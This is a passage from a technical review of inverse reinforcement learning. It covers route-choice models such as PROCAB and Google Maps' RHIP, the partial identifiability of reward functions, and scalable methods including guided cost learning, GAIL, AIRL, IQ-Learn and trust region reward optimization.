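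Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 1,881 trips and compared PROCAB with a Markov model and with Predestination, a system by John Krumm and Eric Horvitz that divides the map into a grid. The table gives the average error in kilometres. For PROCAB and Predestination, the predicted destination is the average of the possible destinations, weighted by probability.

| Share of trip observed | PROCAB | Predestination, 40 × 40 grid | Predestination, 80 × 80 grid | Markov model, 10 × 10 grid |
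|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.70 | 7.74 | 8.69 | 9.31 |
| 20% | 5.81 | 7.53 | 7.27 | 8.50 |
| 40% | 5.01 | 5.77 | 5.28 | 7.91 |
| 60% | 4.70 | 4.83 | 4.46 | 7.58 |
| 80% | 3.98 | 4.12 | 3.95 | 7.09 |
| 90% | 3.32 | 3.79 | 3.69 | 6.74 |

PROCAB did best early in the trip and again near the end, but the finer version of Predestination was slightly ahead at 60% and 80%. Predestination assumes that all drivers want to save time, and learns only how efficiently they do it. This simple assumption probably did so well because, by the middle of a trip, the direction of travel reveals most of what can be known about the destination, and the driver's tastes add little. The original Predestination might have done better still, because Ziebart and colleagues' version used a less detailed prior. Taxi drivers' destinations are also hard to predict, since they visit far more places than most people do.

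### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to a road network with 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust still called it the largest published use of IRL in the real world.

*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) is best known for reporting a 16–24% improvement in "route quality", the percentage of trips that exactly match the suggested route. The existing system added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted travel time. Its routes matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide, while routes based on the learned rewards matched 49.6%, a gain of 6.8 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms. The 24% figure is for two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds, where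 matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6% in nine test cities. Google had no worldwide data for two-wheelers.

An exact match is a strict test, because a route of 100 segments fails if it differs by one side street. The average overlap between suggested and driven routes, counted in road segments, rose only from 69.1% to 72.1% for cars worldwide, so many of the newly matched routes were probably almost right before.

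The main obstacle was computation, since every update of the rewards requires more planning. Maximum entropy is especially slow because it takes every route to the destination into account. The new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), does this only for the first H steps away from the demonstrated route. Beyond that, it models the driver as taking the single best route, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. RHIP reduces to maximum margin planning at H = 0, uses the softmax rule of Bayesian IRL at H = 1, and is maximum entropy when H has no limit. The best setting was H = 10, which trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues also trained a separate model for each region of the world, and compressed the map by merging stretches of road that offer no choice. The compression made training 2.7 times as fast.

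Using rewards also kept the system small enough to run. A table of policies would need an entry for every combination of road segment, turn and destination, while a table of rewards can leave out the destination. Google can therefore compute the reward of each segment once, store it, and use an ordinary route planner to find a route whenever someone asks for directions.

RHIP was hardly more accurate than the older methods. It matched 50.3% of car trips in the nine test cities, compared with 50.1% for maximum entropy with the same kind of reward function. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people, like RHIP, may plan the next stretch in detail and the rest roughly, but such a small difference is weak evidence for that.

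The form of the reward function mattered much more. With a weighted sum of road features, RHIP matched 45.5% of car trips in these cities, against 42.7% for the existing system. Giving each road segment its own adjustable reward raised this to 49.3%, and adding a neural network brought it to 50.3%. Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are these adjustments to individual segments.

Many of the largest adjustments correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google had marked a road as private because of a gate, and sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers kept going through it, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This correction makes Google Maps more useful, but it reflects a map error rather than a preference, so it doesn't help predict what the same drivers would do in another city.

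It is also hard to learn preferences from these trips because the app was giving every driver directions while it collected the data. A driver who simply obeys the app reveals the criteria Google previously used to choose routes, along with a willingness to follow instructions. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel behaviour research, object that routes selected by a platform need not reveal the population's preferences. Barnes and colleagues themselves expect some of the learned rewards to differ from users' real preferences, even after careful data cleaning.

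### Newer route models

The argument for learning rewards is that they should work better than copied behaviour when something changes. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) tested part of this on 24,470 taxi trips in a small area of Shanghai. Its reward function is a neural network that takes the destination into account, so a driver's preferences can change as the trip nears its end. The model predicted routes better than standard economic choice models, including for destinations absent from the training data. It also did consistently better than two methods that only imitate behaviour, though not by much. Zhao and Liang left out trips of fewer than 15 road segments because about 80% of those followed the shortest path, which left little variation to explain.

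They also removed a road from the map and showed how the predictions changed. The closure was hypothetical, so there were no real trips to compare with the new predictions.

In October 2026, a different approach did better than IRL at reproducing individual routes. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) drops softmax choice and assumes that every driver takes the best route according to how much that driver wants to avoid each road on that trip. A neural network predicts this aversion from the driver's past driving style, the trip and the traffic. It was trained on 80% of 131,792 trips in Seoul. On the other 20%, the average overlap with the real route was 0.666, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhao and Liang's type of model scored 0.445, even when the best of its 30 attempts was counted.

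The perceived costs are harder to trust than the routes. Many sets of costs give the same shortest path, so Kim and colleagues penalise costs that differ greatly from average travel times. The inferred costs look like plausible travel times partly because of this penalty. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much a navigation app guided any given trip.

Researchers have also extended these methods from single trips to whole days. An early model by Ziebart and colleagues, based on time diaries from 12,248 Americans, needed an average of 118.3 bits to encode a person's day. This was only slightly fewer than the 122.6 bits a simple Markov model needed, even though Ziebart's model also used age, gender and time of day. Tran and colleagues list more recent models that learn daily schedules from phone signals and travel surveys. Overall, they judge the evidence to be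 strongest for planning on large networks, rewards that depend on context, filling in incomplete routes and generating schedules, and much weaker for transfer between road networks and for how people respond to real changes, such as a toll.

### Why a driver avoids a road

Ziebart and colleagues describe PROCAB as modelling the reasons for actions instead of the actions themselves. This is true in that it explains a route by the costs of its roads. But they assume that those costs combine time, safety, stress, fuel and other things, and the model learns only the total for each feature. PROCAB learns to avoid the roads that drivers avoid, but they acknowledge that it does not "explicitly understand" that one route is more stressful than another.

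Suppose three drivers will each spend three extra minutes to avoid a narrow road at rush hour. One finds it stressful to squeeze past parked vans, another is afraid of hitting a cyclist, and the third knows from experience that the road is slower than the map suggests. A model trained on their routes learns the same penalty for the road in all three cases. If the city builds a separate cycle path, the second driver may come back, but the other two will probably stay away. The model cannot predict how many will return, because the penalty doesn't record why each driver avoids the road.

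More features help only if they vary separately. Rush hour makes a road both slower and more stressful, so rush-hour trips alone cannot show which of the two drivers are avoiding. Trips on the same road when it is busy but still moving quickly would help. Asking drivers may help too, but their answers can be just as ambiguous. The taxi drivers in Pittsburgh rated accidents as the strongest influence on their routes, at 4.5 out of 5. They could have wanted to avoid danger or just the queue behind the crash.

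Some reasons for a driver's choice of route have nothing to do with preference. Tran and colleagues point out that a traveller who avoids a toll road may be sensitive to the price, but may instead have to drop a child at school by a fixed time, lack access to a vehicle or not know about the road. Traffic may have made the road too slow, or the traveller may have used it during a gap in the GPS record. A flexible reward function can treat all of these as preferences and still predict routes well, as long as nothing changes. Tran and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a model before a toll or closure takes effect and checking its predictions against what people do afterwards, without refitting it.

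## How much of a reward function can behaviour reveal?

Even an observer who has unlimited data, knows the transition probabilities and has the correct behavioural model usually cannot recover a single reward function, because many different ones would produce exactly the same behaviour. Many of the difficulties with drivers could be blamed on too few trips, missing features and an app giving directions, but this problem would remain without them. A reward function is partially identifiable when unlimited data would narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one. Rawat and Rust count this among the basic problems that economists and AI researchers share.

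### Changes that behaviour cannot reveal

Suppose a driver loses 1 point for every metre climbed and gains 1 point for every metre descended. All routes from home to the office have the same net climb, so these points add the same amount to each route's total and cannot affect which one the driver takes. An observer therefore could not learn about the points from any number of the driver's commutes.

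Potential-based shaping is the general version of this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for going from s to the next state s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the driver, γ is 1 and the potential is minus the altitude. The potential of each intermediate state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the potentials of the start and the end remain, and these are the same for every route between the same two places. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies whatever the transition probabilities are. It also preserves softmax choice, as Kang (2026) shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the differences between those values.

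The scale of the rewards is also hard to determine. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the behaviour of a perfectly optimal driver doesn't reveal the scale. A softmax driver chooses more consistently when the rewards are larger, but a larger β has the same effect, so the observer can learn the scale only if they already know β. This problem is mild, because Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who assumes the wrong β but is right about everything else still ranks every policy correctly.

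A more important ambiguity arises when outcomes are random, because different rewards for the outcomes can give an action the same average. The commuter at the junction gets −10 on a clear highway and −40 in a jam, which averages −16 when jams come on 20% of mornings. A commuter who gets −20 on a clear highway and 0 in a jam has the same average and would behave the same way. Skalse and Abate call this change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average for each action. It also allows any reward for a transition that never happens.

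### Optimal and softmax demonstrators

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly what remains ambiguous about the reward function under the three most common behavioural models. Two of them, softmax applied to the optimal values and maximum causal entropy, are equally informative because both determine the reward function up to shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither of these changes affects how policies rank in the demonstrator's environment. So an observer who watches a softmax demonstrator for long enough, and is right about the model, can rank every policy in that environment, including policies the demonstrator would hardly ever follow.

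A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals much less. To build a reward function that fits, one can choose any value ψ(s) for each state, and then any rewards for which

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] = ψ(s) if a is one of the best actions, and < ψ(s) if it isn't.

The inequality puts no limit on how much worse the other actions are. If the commuter takes the highway every morning, the back streets might take an extra minute or an extra hour. The observer can still find the best policy, but generally can't rank the rest. If two actions are equally good and the demonstrator always takes the same one, the observer can't even tell which policies are best.

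### The trivial reward and the swapped destinations

For causal-entropy behaviour, one formula gives every reward function that fits. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use it for rewards that change over time. For fixed rewards and β = 1, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)],

where ν can be any function of the state. The observer knows π, the policy, but is free to choose ν.

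The simplest choice is ν = 0, which leaves r(s, a) = log π(a | s). This fits because, if every future state has value zero, Q is log π and its softmax is π. The exponentials of Q in each state then add up to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the values are consistent. (If the model is softmax on the optimal values, the same method works after dividing π by its largest value in each state.) For the commuter who takes the highway on 86% of mornings, this trivial reward is −0.15 for turning onto the highway, −1.95 for turning into the back streets, and 0 everywhere else. It fits perfectly but contains no information about time or traffic, so it still predicts 86% when the roadworks begin. A trivial reward exists for any policy, however foolish, that gives every action some probability, so a perfect fit alone is no evidence that the reward function means anything.

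A smaller example shows how a reward function can fit observed behaviour and still fail to transfer to a changed environment. A person chooses between L and R, with no discounting. L leads to state X, which gives a reward of 2, and R leads to state Y, which gives 1. Another reward function gives 5 for taking L, −3 in X and 1 in Y. Both functions give L a total of 2 and R a total of 1, so they predict the same behaviour. Under softmax with β = 1, the person chooses L 73% of the time. If the destinations are swapped, so that L leads to Y and R leads to X, the first function predicts that the person will usually choose R (2 against 1), while the second predicts L (6 against −3).

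| | L, true reward | R, true reward | L, equivalent reward | R, equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 2 | 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |
| After the swap | 1 | 2 | 5 + 1 = 6 | −3 |

The true reward now favours R, while the equivalent one favours L more strongly than before. A machine that had learned the equivalent reward would almost always choose wrongly.

This failure occurs because the equivalent reward attaches the 5 to the action L instead of to the arrival at X. Before the swap, L always led to X, so the person's behaviour could not reveal the difference. Potential-based shaping alone would not cause the failure. A potential of 5 on X adds 5 to the reward for arriving at X and subtracts 5 from the reward received there. After the swap, R leads to X, so R would receive the 5 and the totals would still be correct.

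Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. If a behavioural model leaves S′-redistribution open, as all three standard ones do, and the transition probabilities change in even one state, however slightly, the observer can't be sure of finding the best policy in the new environment. Some of the reward functions that fit the behaviour will be as wrong there as Skalse and Abate's measure allows. In their example, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where the action "right" leads straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If each gives the mirror-image leftward moves the opposite rewards, both predict the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If the grid stops being slippery, "right" always leads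 straight right, so the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

The same holds when the discount factor changes, and in that case potential-based shaping does cause the problem. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way, and the fitted reward function includes a potential of 1,000 at the stop. A machine that plans with a discount factor of 0.89 gains 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 points on arriving at the stop. It loses 1,000 points on leaving one step later, which it discounts to 890. Stopping therefore adds 10 points that have nothing to do with the person's preferences.

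These worst-case results establish that some of the fitting reward functions transfer badly, but not that an algorithm will usually pick one of them. Skalse and Abate suggest that if true reward functions tend to be simple, an algorithm that prefers simple ones may find one close to the true one with high probability. But the simplest fit can also transfer badly. For the softmax commuter, it gives −4 to the back streets and 0 to everything else, and it would keep sending the commuter onto the highway during the roadworks.

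### What it takes to narrow the set

Economists usually deal with the problem through an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward the observer already knows. Kang sets out the proof, which goes back to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Suppose the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero in every state, and β = 1. The observer can then recover everything else:

1. The difference in value between any action and the anchor is log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s).
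2. The value of each state satisfies V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀]. This equation contains no unknown rewards and has exactly one solution.
3. The value of the anchor is V(s) + log π(a₀ | s), which together with step 1 gives Q for every action. The reward is then r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

If X and Y each had an exit that the observer knew to be worth zero, a softmax person would use it 12% of the time in X and 27% in Y. From these proportions, the observer could infer that staying is worth 2 in X and 1 in Y.

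The method requires someone to know a reward in every state. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which behaviour the model can fit. For the same reason, the data can't show whether the assumed reward is right. If an observer of the original L and R assumes that R, X and Y all have a reward of zero, the method returns a reward of 1 for L. These rewards fit the observed behaviour perfectly but give the wrong prediction after the swap.

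Another remedy is to assume that rewards depend only on the state. This rules out the reward of 5 for taking L, so the observer can work out that X's reward is 1 higher than Y's. Kang shows that the assumption works in general if and only if constants are the only potentials for which Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)] is the same for every action. The junction doesn't meet this condition. The commuter with −10 and −40 and the one with −20 and 0 both have state-only rewards, but they behave identically until the roadworks begin. The assumption may also be false, since some drivers hate left turns wherever they lead. Adversarial IRL, a neural-network method, is designed to learn from data how to divide an action's value into reward and potential, but Kang shows that without further assumptions its ideal solution only recovers log π(a | s).

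The observer can avoid assumptions about the reward function by watching the person in a second environment, where the outcomes of L and R are swapped. Let b be the reward for taking L minus the reward for taking R, and let d be the reward in X minus the reward in Y. Before the swap, the person chooses L 73% of the time, so b + d = 1. After the swap, the person chooses R 73% of the time, so b − d = −1. The only solution is b = 0 and d = 1, which means the person doesn't care about L or R as such and the reward in X is 1 higher than in Y. The observer still can't tell whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101, but here it makes no difference.

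Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved a general result of this kind in 2021. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two environments can be enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, provided they are different enough. In 2024, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour studied how different the environments need to be. In each environment, certain changes to the reward function don't affect behaviour, and they measured the angles between these sets of changes. If the angles are small, the sets are nearly the same, and small errors in the estimated behaviour can become large errors in the reward function.

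Suppose that instead of a full swap, L now leads to X 95% of the time and to Y the other 5%. In theory this is enough, since b + 0.95d = 0.95 again gives d = 1. But the share of L falls only from 73.1% to 72.1%. To tell these two shares apart with reasonable confidence, the observer needs about 16,000 choices in each environment, compared with about ten for the full swap. The method also relies on the person wanting the same things in both environments and knowing that the destinations have changed. Someone who keeps choosing L out of habit would seem to like L for its own sake.

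### Keeping the whole set

If no second environment is available, the observer can report the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues developed methods for estimating this set in 2021 and 2023, including when the observer must also estimate the transition probabilities. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this work assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator.

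Reporting the whole set of reward functions that fit the behaviour is accurate, but a machine that has to act needs some way of choosing among them. Shehab and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which may like B or dislike A. They prefer reward functions that change as rarely as possible over time, or that need as few features as possible. This picks out better candidates if people's rewards have that structure.

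Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose acting on the average, or centroid, of the reward functions that fit the behaviour. In their view, picking any reward function that fits is too optimistic, and preparing for the worst one can be too cautious. Because a policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, the best policy for the average reward function also has the smallest average loss across the set. The set of fitting reward functions is unbounded, so they average over a bounded part of it. They choose the boundary so that, before any observations, all policies are equally probable, which isn't true of the uniform prior from early Bayesian IRL.

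Under causal entropy, the centre of the set is log π(a | s), the trivial reward. This is because every member of the set is log π plus a term that depends on ν, and these terms average to zero if positive and negative values of ν are equally likely. For an optimal demonstrator, the centre gives 1 to each action taken in the visited states and 0 to the alternatives in those states.

This makes the centre easy to estimate from demonstrations alone, without knowing the transition probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli prove how many demonstrations are enough. For causal entropy, the number grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, and it also grows when some states or actions are rare. But a machine that acts on the centre mostly tries to repeat the demonstrated actions. In the example with L and R, it would keep choosing L after the swap. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations include a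 similar case, where the arrow actions work in reverse in the second of two 10-by-10 grids, so "left" moves the agent right. The resulting policies still try to replay the demonstrated actions. The simulations don't test whether this serves the demonstrator. Repeating the actions would suit someone who cared about the actions themselves, but not someone who cared where they led.

### Choosing what to observe

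In active IRL, the observer chooses the situations in which to ask for demonstrations. In Bajgar and colleagues' Bayesian method, the observer picks the starting state from which a demonstration is expected to reveal the most about whether its current policy is making serious mistakes.

They prove an upper bound on the average number of demonstrations this takes. Until some policy is reliably good enough, the current policy must have a real chance of being badly wrong in at least one state, and a demonstration there provides at least a minimum amount of information. Because the initial uncertainty is finite, the process must end. This was the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators, although it assumes softmax choice with a known β. The bound is also extremely loose. With 100 states, four actions, β = 4 and γ = 0.9, it is over a trillion demonstrations for a 90% probability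 of coming within 0.1 of the best possible total reward. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached this standard within about 50 demonstrations.

The tests also exposed a flaw in an earlier method, which collected demonstrations wherever the demonstrator's actions were hardest to predict. One grid contained a "jail" that the agent could never leave. All actions there were equally useless, so the demonstrator chose among them at random, and the earlier method kept collecting demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing. The new method found the best policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs, but in another grid it did no better than an older method based on the risk of large losses.

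Choosing the starting state makes better use of demonstrations, but it can't distinguish reward functions that produce the same behaviour throughout an environment. Distinguishing them requires changing the environment. Villin and colleagues developed a method that chooses among several environments. It calculates how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in each one would respond to each possible change in the reward weights. It first uses every environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the weights, and from then on picks the environment that would reveal the most about whatever is still uncertain.

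Villin and colleagues prove that, after this initial phase, the loss in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. A new environment can add further loss if its best policy depends on something that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations in the available environments won't reduce that further loss.

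They tested the method on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, drawn from up to 10 training environments, and then acted in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the loss in the worst new environment, multiplied by 100. In one test the training environments differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other some were much more unusual than the rest.

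| How the learner was trained | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, active choice after an initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the first test, most of the benefit came from using several environments at all, and choosing them carefully mattered mainly in the second. With only one training environment, the learned reward function did worse in new environments than copying the demonstrator (bottom two rows), which counts against the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. The version that did best (top row) skips the initial phase that the proof requires, so the proof does not cover it.

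In a further test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did after 100. The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. The simulated demonstrator then wandered at random, which revealed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding. This worked because the demonstrator was a program that followed exactly the softmax rule the method assumes. A person who couldn't reach any goal might stand still, search for a gap in the wall or give up, and the method would treat all of these as preferences for particular squares.

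## How were the methods extended to large problems?

The classical methods solve a planning problem for every reward function they try, and they need the transition probabilities to do it. This is feasible on a road map, though Google had to reduce the computation. It is much harder for a robot arm. The arm's positions and speeds vary continuously, so its states can't be listed, and nobody has exact formulas for what happens when a plate touches a dish rack.

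From 2016 onwards, researchers found several ways around the bottleneck. They usually tested a method by training a policy with it and measuring the reward the policy earned in the original environment, which was possible because the demonstrator was usually a program trained on a known reward function. A high score means that the policy reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. It is not evidence that the method found the true reward function, since the trivial reward log π(a | s) also reproduces the behaviour perfectly. To test the learned reward itself, researchers must compare it with the true one or use it to train a new policy in a changed environment.

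### Guided cost learning

Maximum entropy IRL needs the number Z, the sum of exp(−cost) over every possible path. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from a limited number of paths that the robot tried out, so they didn't need to know the transition probabilities. Their method looks for the cost function that minimises

average cost of the demonstrations + log(average over sampled paths of exp(−cost) / q(path)),

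where q(path) is the probability of sampling that path. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that some paths come up more often than others, a technique called importance sampling.

The estimate of Z is useful only if the sample includes good paths. Suppose a robot arm can make a million motions. A thousand of them are good, with exp(−cost) = 1, and for the rest exp(−cost) is one millionth, so Z is about 1,001. A sample of 100 motions chosen uniformly has a 90% chance of missing all the good ones and giving an estimate of 1. If the sampler instead picks a good motion half the time, the estimate from 100 motions is typically within about 10% of the truth. But identifying the good motions requires knowing the cost function.

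Finn and colleagues therefore improved the sampler and the cost function together:

1. Run the current policy a few times and add the resulting paths to the sample.
2. Adjust the cost function to make the demonstrations cheaper relative to the sampled paths.
3. Improve the policy slightly under the new cost function, and return to step 1.

Guided cost learning takes a single small step towards solving the planning problem each time the cost function changes, whereas earlier methods solved the whole problem each time. The cost function is a neural network that works directly on the robot's state, so nobody has to design features. Because such a network can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, Finn and colleagues also penalised costs that change abruptly along a path or fail to fall as a demonstration nears its goal.

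Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot, guiding its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. The robot learned to place a dish in a rack and succeeded every time, while an earlier sampling method always failed. A hand-written cost function made the robot so forceful that it cracked a plate. The second task was to pour almonds into a cup placed in new positions. The robot succeeded 84.7% of the time when it kept adjusting the cost function while practising with the new position, but only 34% of the time when it trained a new policy on a finished cost function. Finn and colleagues concluded that on complex tasks the learned cost functions explain the demonstrations only locally, and noted that one can keep the policy and discard the cost function.

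### Generative adversarial imitation learning

If the policy is all that one wants, it may be unnecessary to learn a cost function at all. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what happens when one infers a cost function by maximum causal entropy and then finds the best policy for it. Their analysis uses the occupancy measure ρ(s, a), which records how often a policy visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted. This amounts to using a separate feature for every combination of state and action. They proved that the two steps together produce the policy that minimises

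−H(π) + ψ\*(ρ of the learner − ρ of the demonstrator),

where H is causal entropy. The function ψ\* measures the mismatch between the two occupancy measures, and its form depends on how the method penalises complicated cost functions. With no penalty, the occupancy measures match exactly. One can therefore skip the cost function and minimise the mismatch directly.

Their method, known as GAIL, does this with two neural networks. One is the learner's policy. The other is a discriminator, D, which estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the learner and not from the demonstrator. The objective is

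minimise over π, maximise over D: E[log D(s, a)] for the learner + E[log(1 − D(s, a))] for the demonstrator − λH(π).

Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the policy so that its behaviour is harder to distinguish from the expert's. The learner only needs to try actions and observe the results.

Ho and Ermon tested how well GAIL achieved its aim of imitating a demonstrator on nine control tasks, most of them in the physics simulator MuJoCo. On a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the demonstrator, it almost always scored at least 0.7 on the harder tasks. It matched the demonstrator at making a simulated humanoid walk, while behavioural cloning stayed below 0.6. However, it needed about as much practice in the simulator as the demonstrator had needed to learn from the true cost function.

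Although the policy steps use log D as a cost function, the discriminator is not a record of what the demonstrator wanted after successful training. The driver from Pair 1, for example, takes the highway 80% of the time. If the learner takes the two routes equally often, the best discriminator gives the highway 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.38 and the local road 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71. The highway has the lower log D, so the learner starts to take it more often. Once the learner also takes it 80% of the time, D is 0.5 for both routes, because the discriminator measures how the learner differs from the driver. Training a new policy on this discriminator would therefore favour neither route.

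### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward function would remain after training. Their method is called AIRL. Here D is the probability that the action came from the demonstrator, and it has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is the part that the network learns. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires exp(f) to equal π(a | s). For the driver in Pair 1, f is log 0.8 = −0.22 for the highway and log 0.2 = −1.61 for the local road. This is the trivial reward again, and Fu and colleagues found that it often just encourages a new policy to repeat the demonstrator's actions after the environment has changed.

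They therefore split f into a reward g and a shaping term that has the same form as potential-based shaping:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Fu and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the value of the state plus a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. A potential can be absorbed into a state-only reward only if it is the same for every state the agent might enter next. If all states are linked, the potential must be the same everywhere, so it changes the reward only by a constant.

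The commuter at the junction shows why it matters whether outcomes are random. The clear highway, the jam and the back streets are all linked through the junction, but the observer still can't tell whether the rewards for the clear and jammed highway are −10 and −40 or −20 and 0. Rawat and Rust describe AIRL's split as approximate when outcomes are random or when the reward isn't restricted to states.

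When Fu and colleagues tested the learned rewards in random MDPs with 16 states, state-only AIRL recovered the true reward. They also trained it in a maze where the agent had to pass a wall on the left, then moved the wall so that the agent had to pass it on the right. State-only AIRL was the only method whose learned reward consistently led a new policy to the goal. The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. They shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and GAIL's original policy scored −58.8.

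State-only AIRL ranked lower on ordinary imitation tests. With the undamaged ant, it scored 1,089.3 and GAIL scored 1,358.7. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, it scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8. Someone who chose a method by its imitation score would have picked GAIL for the ant, but GAIL's policy couldn't move forwards once the legs were disabled.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists later attempts to improve on AIRL, including a method that adjusts the reward function until a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations more closely.

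### IQ-Learn

Training two networks against each other is often unstable, and small changes in the settings can ruin the result. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoided the contest by learning only Q, the value of each action in each state. Under softmax choice, Q determines the policy, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the reward function as well:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V is the soft maximum of Q.

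IQ-Learn looks for the Q that maximises

E[φ(r(s, a))] over the demonstrations − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)],

where s₀ is a starting state. The first term favours high rewards for what the demonstrator did. The second stops the method from raising the value of everything, because V rises when any available behaviour looks good. One choice for φ is x − x²/(4α), which discourages very large rewards. With a limited number of actions, the objective has a single peak, so the learner can simply climb it. With continuous actions, the method also trains a policy network to approximate the softmax. Garg and colleagues needed fewer than 15 lines of code to add this to standard reinforcement learning programs.

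IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on the humanoid task after learning from a single demonstration, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL. Garg and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between the recovered reward and the true reward on Hopper, a one-legged jumping task. This is evidence about the reward as well as the behaviour, but it comes from the environment in which the method was trained. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the transition probabilities, so they cannot simply be reused in other environments.

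### Trust region reward optimization

In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (NeurIPS 2025), Chen, Zou and colleagues tried to guarantee that no training step would make the result worse. They showed that IQ-Learn and several other non-adversarial methods are all designed, with minor variations, to maximise the probability of the demonstrator's actions. An update to the reward function that is too large can fail to raise this probability, because the update is calculated from the old policy, and the best policy changes with the reward.

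Write ℓ for the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, up to a constant. Let ℓ_old be an approximation to it that keeps the old policy fixed. Chen and colleagues proved that

ℓ(new reward) ≥ ℓ_old(new reward) − C × (largest change in any single reward).

The two sides are equal if the reward doesn't change, so an update that raises the right-hand side must also raise ℓ. The method, trust region reward optimization, repeatedly picks the reward function that maximizes the right-hand side. The guarantee assumes a finite number of actions, bounded rewards and an exact solution for the best policy each time.

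The guarantee that the fit never gets worse is weaker than it sounds, because C is so large that the procedure, followed exactly, would never change the reward function. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, C is about 2.7 billion. If no reward changes by more than ε, ℓ_old can rise by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε, while the penalty can be as large as 2.7 billion times ε. The same comparison holds for any number of actions and any γ, so the right-hand side is always highest when the reward function stays as it is.

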